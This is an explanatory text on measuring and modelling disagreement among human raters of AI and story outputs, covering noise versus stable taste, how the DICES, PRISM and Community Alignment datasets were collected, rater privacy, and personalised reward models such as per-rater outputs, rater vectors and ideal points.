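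The split determines how accurately any system could predict the ratings. A system that predicts the story's average rating for everyone has a mean squared error of 1.0. Allowing for each rater's leniency reduces that to 0.8, and also knowing everyone's taste perfectly would reduce it to 0.4. To do better, the system would have to predict people's slips and moods. In this example, 40% of the disagreement is noise, and a developer who treats all of it as noise discards the 60% that comes from leniency and taste.

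A rater's own earlier rating isn't a perfect forecast either. It would have a mean squared error of 0.8 here, because both ratings contain passing variation. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) says that people's earlier film ratings match their later ones better than existing forecasts do, but are still noisy, so a good enough forecast could beat them.

The timing of the repeat rating affects how much noise is measured. If it comes too soon, people may remember their first answer and copy it, which hides some of the noise. If it comes years later, their tastes may really have changed, and that change will be counted as noise.

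If nobody has collected repeat ratings, researchers can check whether a person's other ratings help to predict a given one. If they do, some of the disagreement must be stable, because random errors can't be predicted from other ratings. When Higashi gave a model 20 of each person's ratings of faces, the correlation between its predictions and the person's remaining ratings rose from 0.590 to 0.622. The gain was about three times as large for artworks, but there was no detectable gain for smells, which 55 people rated. This method gives only a minimum for the amount of stable disagreement, because whatever the model can't predict may be noise or may be taste too unusual for the model to pick up.

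### Repeats of a forced choice

The same problem arises with comparisons, where a 60–40 split can come from divided raters or from undecided ones. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no amount of anonymous, one-off data can settle this, and that repeat answers from the same raters can. Here are three ways in which story A could get 60% of the labels against story B:

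| Why 60% of labels favour A | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| Every rater chooses A six times out of ten | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose A, and the rest have no preference and pick at random | 48% | 40% |

One-off labels contain only the middle column, which is the same in every row. The gap between the two percentages measures lasting disagreement. (It equals half the variance, between raters, of their average answer, counting A as +1 and B as −1.)

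Repeating a question still can't distinguish a rater who is torn from one who doesn't care, since both will change their answers. Telling them apart requires a "no preference" button on the form. Personalising the system makes sense if raters are settled but divided, while averaging their answers makes sense if they share one view and answer noisily. If they have no preference, the developer should ask a better question or leave the pair alone. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data. They also assume that a rater's two answers are independent once the rater's stable preferences are accounted for, which wouldn't hold if the rater remembered the earlier answer.

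### When raters' bad days coincide

Temporary variation in ratings cancels out in a large average if some raters are having a good day while others are having a bad one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what would happen if it didn't cancel, and suggests that people who rate chatbot replies under sustained stress may start to prefer different replies, such as those that offer stronger and more immediate emotional validation.

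Suppose rested raters choose reply A half the time and exhausted raters choose it 70% of the time. If half the labels come from exhausted raters, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model learns to score it higher although rested raters have no preference. Collecting another million labels under the same conditions would only measure the 60% more precisely, even if every rater worked independently. If many raters also have a bad week at the same time, their labels are correlated, and a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent ones.

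Repeat ratings could miss this effect too. If people give both ratings during the same exhausting month, the effect will look like stable taste. Detecting it would require repeat ratings under different working conditions and a record of those conditions. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes include rater identities, but they seldom show how long a rater had been working or what they had seen beforehand.

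So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody has shown the effect in a particular model. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who rank ordinary replies. But some workers may do both jobs and could carry the strain from one to the other.

### A toxicity classifier scored against individuals

Gordon and colleagues showed in 2021 how much stable disagreement could matter. They used a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which between four and ten people had labelled each of 1.8 million online comments as toxic or not. The best published classifier scored 0.95 on ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But classifiers are usually tested against the raters' combined label for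 each comment, so the 0.95 doesn't account for raters who disagreed with that label.

The researchers wanted to score classifiers against each person's primary label instead. Fortunately, the dataset included 100,696 labels from people who had seen the same comment more than once. Let p be the probability that someone gives a label other than their primary one. Their two answers differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is

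r = 2p(1 − p).

On comments where between 55% and 60% of raters had chosen the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. This makes p, the chance that a label randomly departs from the rater's usual one, about 0.18. Random departures move a split towards 50–50, so the method corrects for them by moving it away from 50–50. If 60% of raters called a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.60 − p) / (1 − 2p), or about 65%.

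The researchers then imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's label. It would score 1.0 on the usual test, but against the corrected individual labels it scored 0.73 and caught only 49% of people's "toxic" judgements. The correction raised its score only from 0.70 to 0.73, so on this estimate most of the disagreement was stable and not noise. A real classifier that scored 0.97 on the usual test also scored 0.73 against the corrected labels. The majority label did much better on two tasks with clearer answers, matching 99.7% of individual labels for the meanings of words and 91.1% for everyday objects in pictures.

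The paper's headline, "from .95 to .73", therefore compares the best real classifier on the usual test with a hypothetical perfect one on the new test. The 0.73 figure also depends on how the researchers estimated the noise. When they ignored repeat labels and inferred people's consistency from patterns across their other labels, the score was 0.81. They also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, which made their usual answer fairly clear. The correction closed about a third of the gap between the ROC AUC calculated from single labels and the one calculated from usual answers.

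The 0.73 limit applies to a classifier that outputs only yes or no, although the paper treats it as the best possible score. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would do somewhat better. It still couldn't reach 1.0, because a single score for a comment can't match the views of people who disagree about it. The classifiers in the study are long out of date, but a better model would face the same limit as long as it gave everyone the same verdict.

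### Noticing different things or wanting different things

Repeat ratings can't show whether raters disagree because they notice different things or because they value different things. An editor who misses a subplot on every reading will keep giving the same low rating, and so will an editor who sees the subplot and hates it. To tell the two editors apart, researchers have to ask about particular qualities as well as the overall rating.

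The *JudgeProfile* study did this with LLM judges, which mostly agreed about attributes even when they chose different winners. Cao and colleagues asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times. Judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of these attribute comparisons, compared with 85.9% for judges that chose different winners. When two judges agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, and there were at least 20 of these, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time.

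A small human study showed a similar pattern. Seven people judged 23 pairs of responses, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21 pairs, the raters agreed on which response was better 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. However, the researchers had picked pairs with easily visible differences and asked about only two or three attributes per pair. The raters also gave their overall verdict first, which may have influenced their other answers. The study shows that people can agree on the attributes and still disagree on which response is better, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

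For the language models, the high agreement on attributes depends on discarding inconsistent answers, which left only 22% of the possible attribute comparisons between judges who picked different winners. The judges gave their overall verdicts only once, so those were not filtered for consistency. When Cao and colleagues used just the first answer to each attribute question, agreement between judges who picked different winners fell from 85.9% to 69.5%. Across all the pairs they could match, agreement with these first answers was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall verdicts, so it was no longer higher on attributes. Either much of the apparent difference in perception was inconsistency within each judge, or the filter had kept the easy comparisons.

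The average also hides low agreement on factual accuracy. Judges that chose different winners agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. Agreement on the correctness of final answers was about as low. When two judges name different responses as more accurate, at least one is wrong, so in roughly a third of these comparisons the disagreement involves an error and can't be explained by taste.

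Another test suggests that perceptions matter at least as much as priorities. A judge's own attribute answers and priorities correctly predicted its overall verdict 82.2% of the time. Replacing its priorities with another judge's reduced this to 79.9%, while replacing its attribute answers reduced it to 73.9%. The two replacements weren't equally drastic, so the test doesn't show how much perceptions and priorities each contribute, but it gives no reason to think that judges differ only in their priorities.

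Changing the judges' priorities helped them match a given standard. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute answers but used the labels in each of 17 datasets to learn new attribute weights, which set how much each quality counts. Average agreement with labels held back for testing rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The standards differed considerably between datasets. For example, picking the wordier response matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and only 27% in another. Part of the gain came from a dataset in which differences in style revealed the answer. Without that dataset, the average gain was 4 percentage points instead of 5.5.

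With 256 labels from each dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four models compared. With all the training labels, fine-tuning won on three of the four, perhaps because it could correct the judges' assessments of attributes or learn priorities that vary by question. The labels came from people, AI systems and benchmark designers, so the new weights describe a dataset's standard rather than any one person's. Even after reweighting, the judges disagreed with 28% of the test labels. Some of those labels may be slips, some of the judges' attribute answers may be wrong, and a fixed set of weights may be too simple. Repeat labels from the same raters would at least show how many of the labels are slips.

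## How are ratings collected so that they can be traced to their makers?

Repeat labels help only if somebody recorded who gave the first ones, and often nobody did. Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons, but it doesn't identify who made each one.

Three public datasets do keep raters apart:

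- DICES. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked people whether a chatbot's replies were safe, in conversations where someone had tried to provoke it.
- PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and score the replies.
- Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had people in five countries pick the best of four replies.

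### Whom to recruit

It is safest to choose raters from the audience itself. To simulate what happens when a narrower group decides, Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of participants from their data, picked the chatbot each group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited the wider population. Small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a chatbot that suited the US population poorly, and groups of 100 men did worse than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people did better than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. The most popular chatbot was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

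Recruiting the intended mix of raters is difficult. Aroyo and colleagues planned one DICES set with equal numbers of Americans in 12 groups, made by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. After they removed careless raters, 104 people remained, 49 of them in the youngest band. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Its researchers ran 33 national studies to cover the rest of the world, but 94% of the participants in their "Middle East" category came from Israel.

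Zhang and colleagues wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI. Their first sample was far from this, so they recruited again from the missing groups and then selected subsets, 2,215 people in all, that roughly balance age, gender and ethnicity. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but every rater had to know some English because the instructions were in English. A verdict learned from the French raters therefore predicts the preferences of French people who know English and do paid labelling work, and should be labelled that way.

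Researchers also have to decide which raters to remove, and a careless filter can exclude people because of their taste. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 American raters for signs of low-quality work, such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label. But someone who sincerely found every conversation safe would also give them all the same label. Zhang and colleagues used a test that depends less on opinion. They occasionally showed raters a request for, say, a school science essay, followed by one essay and three irrelevant replies, such as a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed these tests twice during training had to leave. Together with other quality checks, this removed more than 350 people.

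### What to record about each rater

The most useful thing to record is a persistent identifier, a code that stays the same across everything a person rates. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, trained models to predict individual raters' labels in seven datasets on subjects such as hate speech, emotions and sexism. Giving the model a code for the rater as well as the text improved its predictions in all seven, by 0.4 to 9 points on F1, a measure of classification accuracy scored here out of 100. The code doesn't record a person's age or politics, but it lets the model link ratings by the same person.

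Background information lets researchers check whether groups differ, even if it doesn't predict an individual's judgements. Researchers must also decide how to categorise it. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. The team used GPT-4 Turbo to sort these answers into groups, but it classified "american" as white, so two researchers checked the results by hand. The team published the original answers alongside the groups, so later users can sort them differently.

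PRISM also records what people say they value. Before using any chatbot, participants wrote instructions for an ideal one, described their own principles and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. After each conversation, they rated their favourite reply on the same qualities and said how much each had mattered to their choice. Their earlier answers correlated only weakly with these later ones. The topics or the design of the task may partly explain this, but a developer can't assume that a questionnaire about values can replace actual ratings.

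DICES includes the time each American rater spent on each conversation, which helps to identify people who clicked through without paying attention. A dataset can also include a general description of its raters. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) proposes a standard field for their demographics and uses DICES as an example. Users can learn from such a field who the raters were overall, but not who made any single rating.

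### Many ratings per person, or many people per item

Ratings cost money. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour, and Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. For a fixed number of ratings,

total ratings = raters × items per rater = items × raters per item.

Here are three ways to spend 10,000 ratings on stories:

| Raters | Stories per rater | Different stories | Raters per story |
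|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 50 raters, a developer can learn a good deal about each person's taste but little about how opinion divides on any one story. If 60% of all readers would like a story, the share among five random readers has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. With 100 readers per story, the error falls to about 5 points, but if each reader rates only ten stories, the developer learns little about individual tastes. The design in the bottom row, where everybody rates everything, does reasonably well on both counts. However, it covers only 100 stories, compared with 2,000 in the top row, so it can't detect a taste for something those 100 stories lack. All the designs also need some repeated items to measure retest variation.

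The number of ratings per person seems to matter most for predicting an individual's ratings. Sarumi and colleagues split their seven datasets into thousands of smaller ones to see what correlated with better predictions. When they held the number of raters fixed, the correlation between ratings per person and improvement over a text-only model was 0.47. In trials with 18 or fewer raters, the correlation between the number of raters and improvement was only 0.16. On most datasets, the improvement levelled off after a couple of hundred ratings per person. The study used yes-or-no labels and small language models, so a newer model might need fewer ratings, and a subtler taste might need more.

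Evaluation can require more people than developers expect. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many ratings a test needs to reach statistically significant results. In one comparison using DICES, the best number of raters per item was 40 when the analysis ignored that the same people rated many items, and 100 when it accounted for this. This is probably because a harsh rater is harsh on every item, so one person's ratings carry less independent information than the same number of ratings from different people.

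The best way to split a budget between new items and repeat ratings also depends on the purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that, under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones. That advice suits a developer who wants to rank systems, but one who wants to report how readers divide over a particular story needs several ratings of that story. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), adding judges improved the combined ranking when there were plenty of comparisons, but made it noisier when there were few, because each judge then had too little data.

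A developer could also save money by assigning more raters to the items that divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends this, having found that the disagreement models predicted from an item alone correlated moderately with actual disagreement among raters. But the models often underestimated disagreement on items where raters took opposite sides, so a developer who relied on these predictions would tend to assign too few raters to the items that most needed them.

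The three datasets divide their budgets very differently:

| | DICES (American set) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 104 after removals | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Work per rater | All 350 conversations | Median of 6 conversations and 19 comparisons | Median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons |
| Raters per item | 104 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Form of answer | Yes, no or unsure, on 16 safety questions | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Best of four, often with a reason |
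| Known about raters | Age band, gender, race or ethnicity | Detailed background and stated values | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics |

DICES is the best of the three for studying how opinion divides on a single item. A second set has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from India and the United States. DICES also shows how much the results depend on whose labels are used. In the American set, Google's safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, mostly because the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". But DICES covers safety in deliberately provocative chats, so it can't show what anyone enjoys.

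PRISM covers far more people and subjects, and is the only one of the three to link ratings to a detailed account of what each person says they value. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reports experiments on fine-tuning models for individual users, uses it because few datasets have the features that such work needs. PRISM's weakness is that participants wrote their own prompts. If one person scores replies about abortion and another scores replies about recipes, their scores differ partly because the topics do. However, the researchers found that preferences still differed within clusters of people who happened to ask the same thing, including seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists.

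As a compromise, Community Alignment had raters first judge replies to prompts shared with many others, then write prompts of their own. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, more than three times as many as in PRISM but well below the couple of hundred at which Sarumi's gains levelled off. Ten raters per prompt give only a rough estimate of how opinion is spread. If 60% of them prefer a reply, the standard error on that share is about 15 percentage points.

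### Scores or comparisons, and whose view to ask for

Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, and partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. If one reader gives story A 90 out of 100 and story B 20, and another gives them 52 and 50, both answers become "A beats B" as comparisons. The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants, so that they wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.

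Scores also have drawbacks. Picking a point on a scale takes more thought than choosing the better of two items, which adds noise, and scores also reflect how lenient each rater is. Comparisons remove the effect of leniency because it applies equally to both items. Kirk and colleagues later wrote that it might have been wiser to make people rank the replies, or to collect both scores and rankings, despite the extra effort for participants.

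Zhang and colleagues asked raters only for the best of four replies, so the order of the other three is unknown. But for 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice. One praised a reply for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Unlike a score or a choice, such an explanation directly suggests which qualities matter to the rater.

Raters need to know whose view they are giving. Community Alignment's instructions told them to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or other people might value. PRISM gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. DICES raters applied Google's criteria, such as whether a reply could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm. Of Sarumi's seven datasets, only two clearly encouraged raters to be subjective. Applying a model of personal taste to the other five risks mistaking different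 readings of the rules for different tastes.

A developer might instead ask raters to guess what others would think. In the invented example from the start, an editor who gives a story 1 might guess that casual readers would give it 4. Their average was 4.67, so the guess was off by 0.67. Guesses could help when the audience is hard to reach, and comparing some of them with real ratings would show how far to trust them. But a guess may repeat a stereotype. The form should also ask for the guess separately from the editor's own rating, because a dataset that contains only "editor: 4" doesn't show whether the editor liked the story or expected casual readers to like it.

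### Why near-identical replies hide people's tastes

Even with careful recruitment and a well-designed form, ratings won't show how raters differ if the replies they choose from are too similar. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the replies are secular, both groups will choose on some other basis, such as length, and their choices won't reveal this difference.

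The Bradley–Terry formula makes the problem precise. Let w be how much a rater cares about some quality, and d how much more of it reply A has than reply B. If the replies are otherwise equal, then

P(rater picks A) = σ(w × d).

If the quality is religious content, a religious rater might have w = 2 and a secular one w = −2. When d is 1, the religious rater picks A 88% of the time and the secular one 12%, so a handful of choices will usually tell them apart. When d is 0.05, they pick A 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,600 choices from one rater to be reasonably sure which way that person leans. When d is 0, both pick A half the time, so their choices can't show which way either leans.

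Zhang and colleagues tested whether real chatbots leave this kind of gap. They surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person chose one of four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. For most requests, the replies varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. People within each country differed widely on both dimensions.

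The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the replies were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive, and fell within a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Drawing several replies from the same model didn't add much variety. On average, a set of four replies included at least one traditional one only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

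The 41% figure doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the usual replies. One of the four options was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model, and the main analysis leaves out all cases where someone picked it. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. Zhang and colleagues left these cases out because the ordinary reply usually duplicated one side of the value dimension, which skewed the options. So the survey is good evidence that people's values vary more than the models' replies do, but weaker evidence about how many people want something different from the usual replies.

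As a remedy, the researchers propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by prompting one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

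To test whether the wider choice helped models learn, the researchers gave each PRISM prompt three different sets of replies: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and a varied set from the one Llama model. GPT-4o then acted as a rater with a fixed preference, such as for the more traditional reply. The researchers trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare their replies with those of the untrained versions. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, the larger model gave a more traditional reply than its untrained version 50% of the time after training on independent samples, 53% with the 21-model replies and 82% with the varied set. Across four values, four training methods and two models, the varied set did best in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller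 model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

The imaginary raters in this test had a single, perfectly consistent preference, and GPT-4o both made the choices and marked the results. The test shows that varied replies make a preference learnable, but not how well a model would learn a real person's mixture of preferences. The prompt also specifies diversity only in values. If four stories differ in their morals but share the same smooth prose, choices between them won't reveal who prefers rough prose. Before generating the options, a developer needs some idea of which qualities the audience disagrees about.

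### What happens when the ratings train a model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested several of these design choices by training models on the resulting ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person saw five prompts, each with one reply, and rated every reply on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filters so that people would see plenty of objectionable text.

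The groups differed on average, after adjustment for the other characteristics that the researchers had recorded:

- Men rated replies as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.
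- People aged 51 to 60 found them 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups the researchers used for training.

Ali and colleagues next trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Replies scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity, out of 100, when the models were trained on women's ratings rather than men's. Emotional-awareness scores were about 5 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and about 5 points higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

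But GPT-4o-mini gave these scores. The researchers found 85% agreement between its scores and expert human judgements, but they didn't report scores from the groups whose ratings had trained the models. Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original replies than white participants had, so they might also have seen more in the trained models' replies. The result shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but it shows that one group's feedback produces a more emotionally aware model only by the standard of GPT-4o-mini and those experts.

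The researchers compared scales by merging the five-point toxicity ratings into three categories or two. Toxicity fell relative to the untrained models by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was 22% larger with five points than with two. However, the two-point version also discarded every neutral rating, so it had less data. We also can't tell from this experiment how people would have answered a yes-or-no question, because everyone filled in a five-point form.

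The biggest differences came from the treatment of disagreement:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which seems right. But averaging did nearly as well, and an average doesn't show who gave which rating. The benefit seems to come mainly from keeping the strength of people's opinions, and the experiment gives little reason to think that tracing each rating to its maker reduced toxicity. Some of the differences may also reflect the amount of data, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the items and the unanimous set was therefore small. Keeping every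 rating still produced one model for everybody, and its lower toxicity doesn't measure how well it represents the people who disagreed.

When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and improved emotional awareness about three times as much.

The design works better for estimating group averages than for studying individuals. Five items per person are far too few to learn anyone's taste, and an average of 3.1 raters per item gives only a crude picture of how much people disagree. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample had too few conservatives, older adults and people from gender minorities.

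### Consent and privacy

To keep ratings traceable, researchers have to store information about each rater. In PRISM's consent form, the researchers told participants that their answers would be stored under a numeric code and published for future research. Participants could skip questions about their background and could withdraw their data within 14 days. The dataset's terms forbid attempts to identify participants, and the researchers promise to remove a person's data within 30 days of verifying a request. But they can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

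Kirk and colleagues say that a risk of identification remains. The conversations cover abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships, and a code links each one to a detailed profile of the participant. Software searched the text for phone numbers and email addresses. The researchers read the 167 participant-written passages it flagged and found no real personal details, but this kind of search would miss identifying information such as an unusual job in a small town.

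Even a few broad categories can make raters easier to identify. The American set in DICES has 104 raters, described by two genders, three age bands and five racial or ethnic categories. That makes 30 combinations, with an average of three or four people in each. Anyone who knew that an acquaintance had taken part could probably narrow the search to a few records, each with 350 judgements about subjects such as race and politics. The survey also asked about sexual orientation, disability and being transgender, always with an option not to answer, but Aroyo and colleagues list only gender, race or ethnicity, age and location among the published details. The consent form allowed Google to share de-identified data for any purpose and without limit, so raters agreed to uses that nobody could describe to them at the time.

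Community Alignment instructed raters to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details so that the data "cannot be traced back to any individual". A persistent rater code makes that aim harder to achieve, because it links everything a person wrote. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, and one completed 249. Details that are harmless in separate conversations may identify someone when combined.

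Developers can limit the risk to raters by keeping only the data their purpose requires. To predict individuals' ratings, they need a code for each rater and many ratings from each, but they may not need anyone's age or religion. To compare groups, they can publish each rating with a group label and no code, although other researchers then can't tell careless raters from unusual ones. Publishing codes, full profiles and the text of every conversation supports the most kinds of research but also exposes raters the most, so raters should know before they start what will be made public.

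## How can a model learn what one person would judge good?

If the data includes rater codes, a developer can train a model to predict each person's ratings separately. The simplest way is to build one model per person, but few people rate enough for that. A model trained only on an editor's hundred ratings has to learn both what clumsy prose looks like and how much this editor minds it. Other people's ratings can help with the first, because only the second is specific to the editor. Most methods therefore share the bulk of the model between raters and keep a small part for each person, which may be a layer of the network, a short list of numbers or a paragraph of text.

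### A separate output for each rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. In the design that worked best, the language model BERT turns each post into 768 numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater turns them into a probability that this rater would call the post hateful.

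If raters 2, 7 and 11 labelled a post, training adjusts their three output layers and leaves the other 15 unchanged. It also adjusts the shared language model, so every rater's predictions benefit from posts that only other people labelled. After training, the model predicts all 18 raters' labels for any post, including posts none of them has seen. The developer can take a majority vote of the predictions or look at how much they differ. The differences between predictions tracked real disagreement between raters better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did.

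Sharing also saves computing time. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes, compared with 22 for the shared design and 20.5 for a single model trained on the majority vote. The separate models were also less accurate, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts.

But an output layer still needs plenty of labels from its own rater. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 raters had fewer than 1,000 labels each in the training data. The emotions were rare, so some raters' output layers had no positive examples to learn from. The method also takes more resources as the number of raters grows, and some datasets have thousands. A new person has no output layer, so the developer has to collect labels and train one, or use the existing raters' majority judgement.

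Davani and colleagues suggested grouping raters who tend to agree and giving each group one output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this outperforms both majority-vote models and models of individual raters. Each output is then trained on more labels, but it predicts the group's judgement, even for a member with an unusual view.

Sarumi and colleagues compared separate outputs with the simpler rater codes. Each code is a token added to the text, and stands for a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. The tokens did better on all seven datasets, although the researchers had expected separate outputs to do better because they give each rater more adjustable numbers. Some of the tokens' advantage may come from the underlying language models, which differed between the two methods.

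### Rater vectors

The numbers behind such a token are a rater vector, a short list that represents a person's taste. Film recommendation uses the same idea. A table of ratings might have a row for each of 1,000 viewers and a column for each of 500 films. Most of its 500,000 cells would be empty, because no viewer has seen most of the films. If ratings depend on five qualities, each film has a score for each quality and each viewer has a weight for each. The table then needs only 5,000 weights and 2,500 scores, which a developer can estimate from the filled cells and use to predict the empty ones.

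A chatbot's replies don't fit in such a table, because every new reply would need a new column. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, replace the columns with a function φ that takes any prompt x and response y and returns a short list of scores. The reward for person i is

r_i(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ_i,

where θ_i is the person's rater vector and the dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a prediction:

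P(person i prefers A to B) = σ((φ(A) − φ(B)) · θ_i).

Suppose story A scores 2 points higher than story B on pace and 1 point lower on depth. Dana cares mostly about pace, and Eli mostly about depth.

| | Weights (pace, depth) | A's lead in reward | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | (1, 0.5) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Eli | (0.3, 1.5) | 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Their average weights | (0.65, 1) | 1.3 − 1 = 0.3 | 0.57 |

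Dana would choose A 82% of the time and Eli would choose it 29% of the time, but a reader with their average weights would choose A about half the time. A pooled reward model has the same problem. If Dana and Eli contributed equal numbers of choices on this pair, the model's best prediction would be the average of their probabilities, about a 55% chance of choosing A.

Averaging does little harm when the readers agree. If story C scores 1 point higher than story D on both qualities, Dana prefers C with probability 0.82, Eli with probability 0.86 and the average reader with probability 0.84. A pooled model could therefore look accurate on a test made up mostly of such pairs.

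Bose and colleagues find the scores and weights by taking an ordinary reward model and replacing its final layer, which returns one number, with a layer that returns several. They then fit this layer and every known user's weights together, so that the formula predicts each user's choices as well as possible. Each user counts equally, however many comparisons they made. For a new user, they keep the scoring function fixed and learn only the weights, from a handful of comparisons. In *LoRe* the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with five scores only four weights can be chosen freely.

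The learned scores need not match qualities that have names. A model could score stories on "pace plus depth" and "pace minus depth" instead of pace and depth. Dana's weights would then be 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0.5, and every prediction about her would stay the same. A developer therefore has to check what the scores measure before telling Dana that she would like a story for its pace. The *JudgeProfile* study avoided this problem by naming its attributes in advance and learning only the weights, but this misses any quality that nobody listed.

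### Ideal points and prototype users

A reader may like a brisk story and dislike a breathless one, but a positive weight on pace implies that a faster story is always better. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) handles this with the ideal point, an old idea from psychology. Each person has a favourite point in a space of possible responses and prefers responses closer to it.

For example, a reader's ideal pace might be 6 out of 10. If story A has a pace of 9 and story B a pace of 5, their squared distances from the ideal are 9 and 1, so the reader probably prefers B. Someone whose ideal is 9 would prefer A. In practice, a neural network learns the space from people's comparisons, so that distances in it match their preferences.

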